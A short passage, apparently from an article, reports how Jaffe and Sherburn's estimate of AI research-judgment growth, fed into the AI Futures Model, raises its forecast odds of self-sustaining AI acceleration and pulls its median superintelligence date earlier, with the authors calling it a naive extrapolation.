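Jaffe and Sherburn then put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up its own development. This raised the model's probability that better research judgment alone would set off self-sustaining acceleration from 51 to 88 percent, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment in large-scale research improves as quickly as it does on problems that fit on a single chip. If AI research can accelerate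 this way, a crash that began after the acceleration started might do little to stop it.
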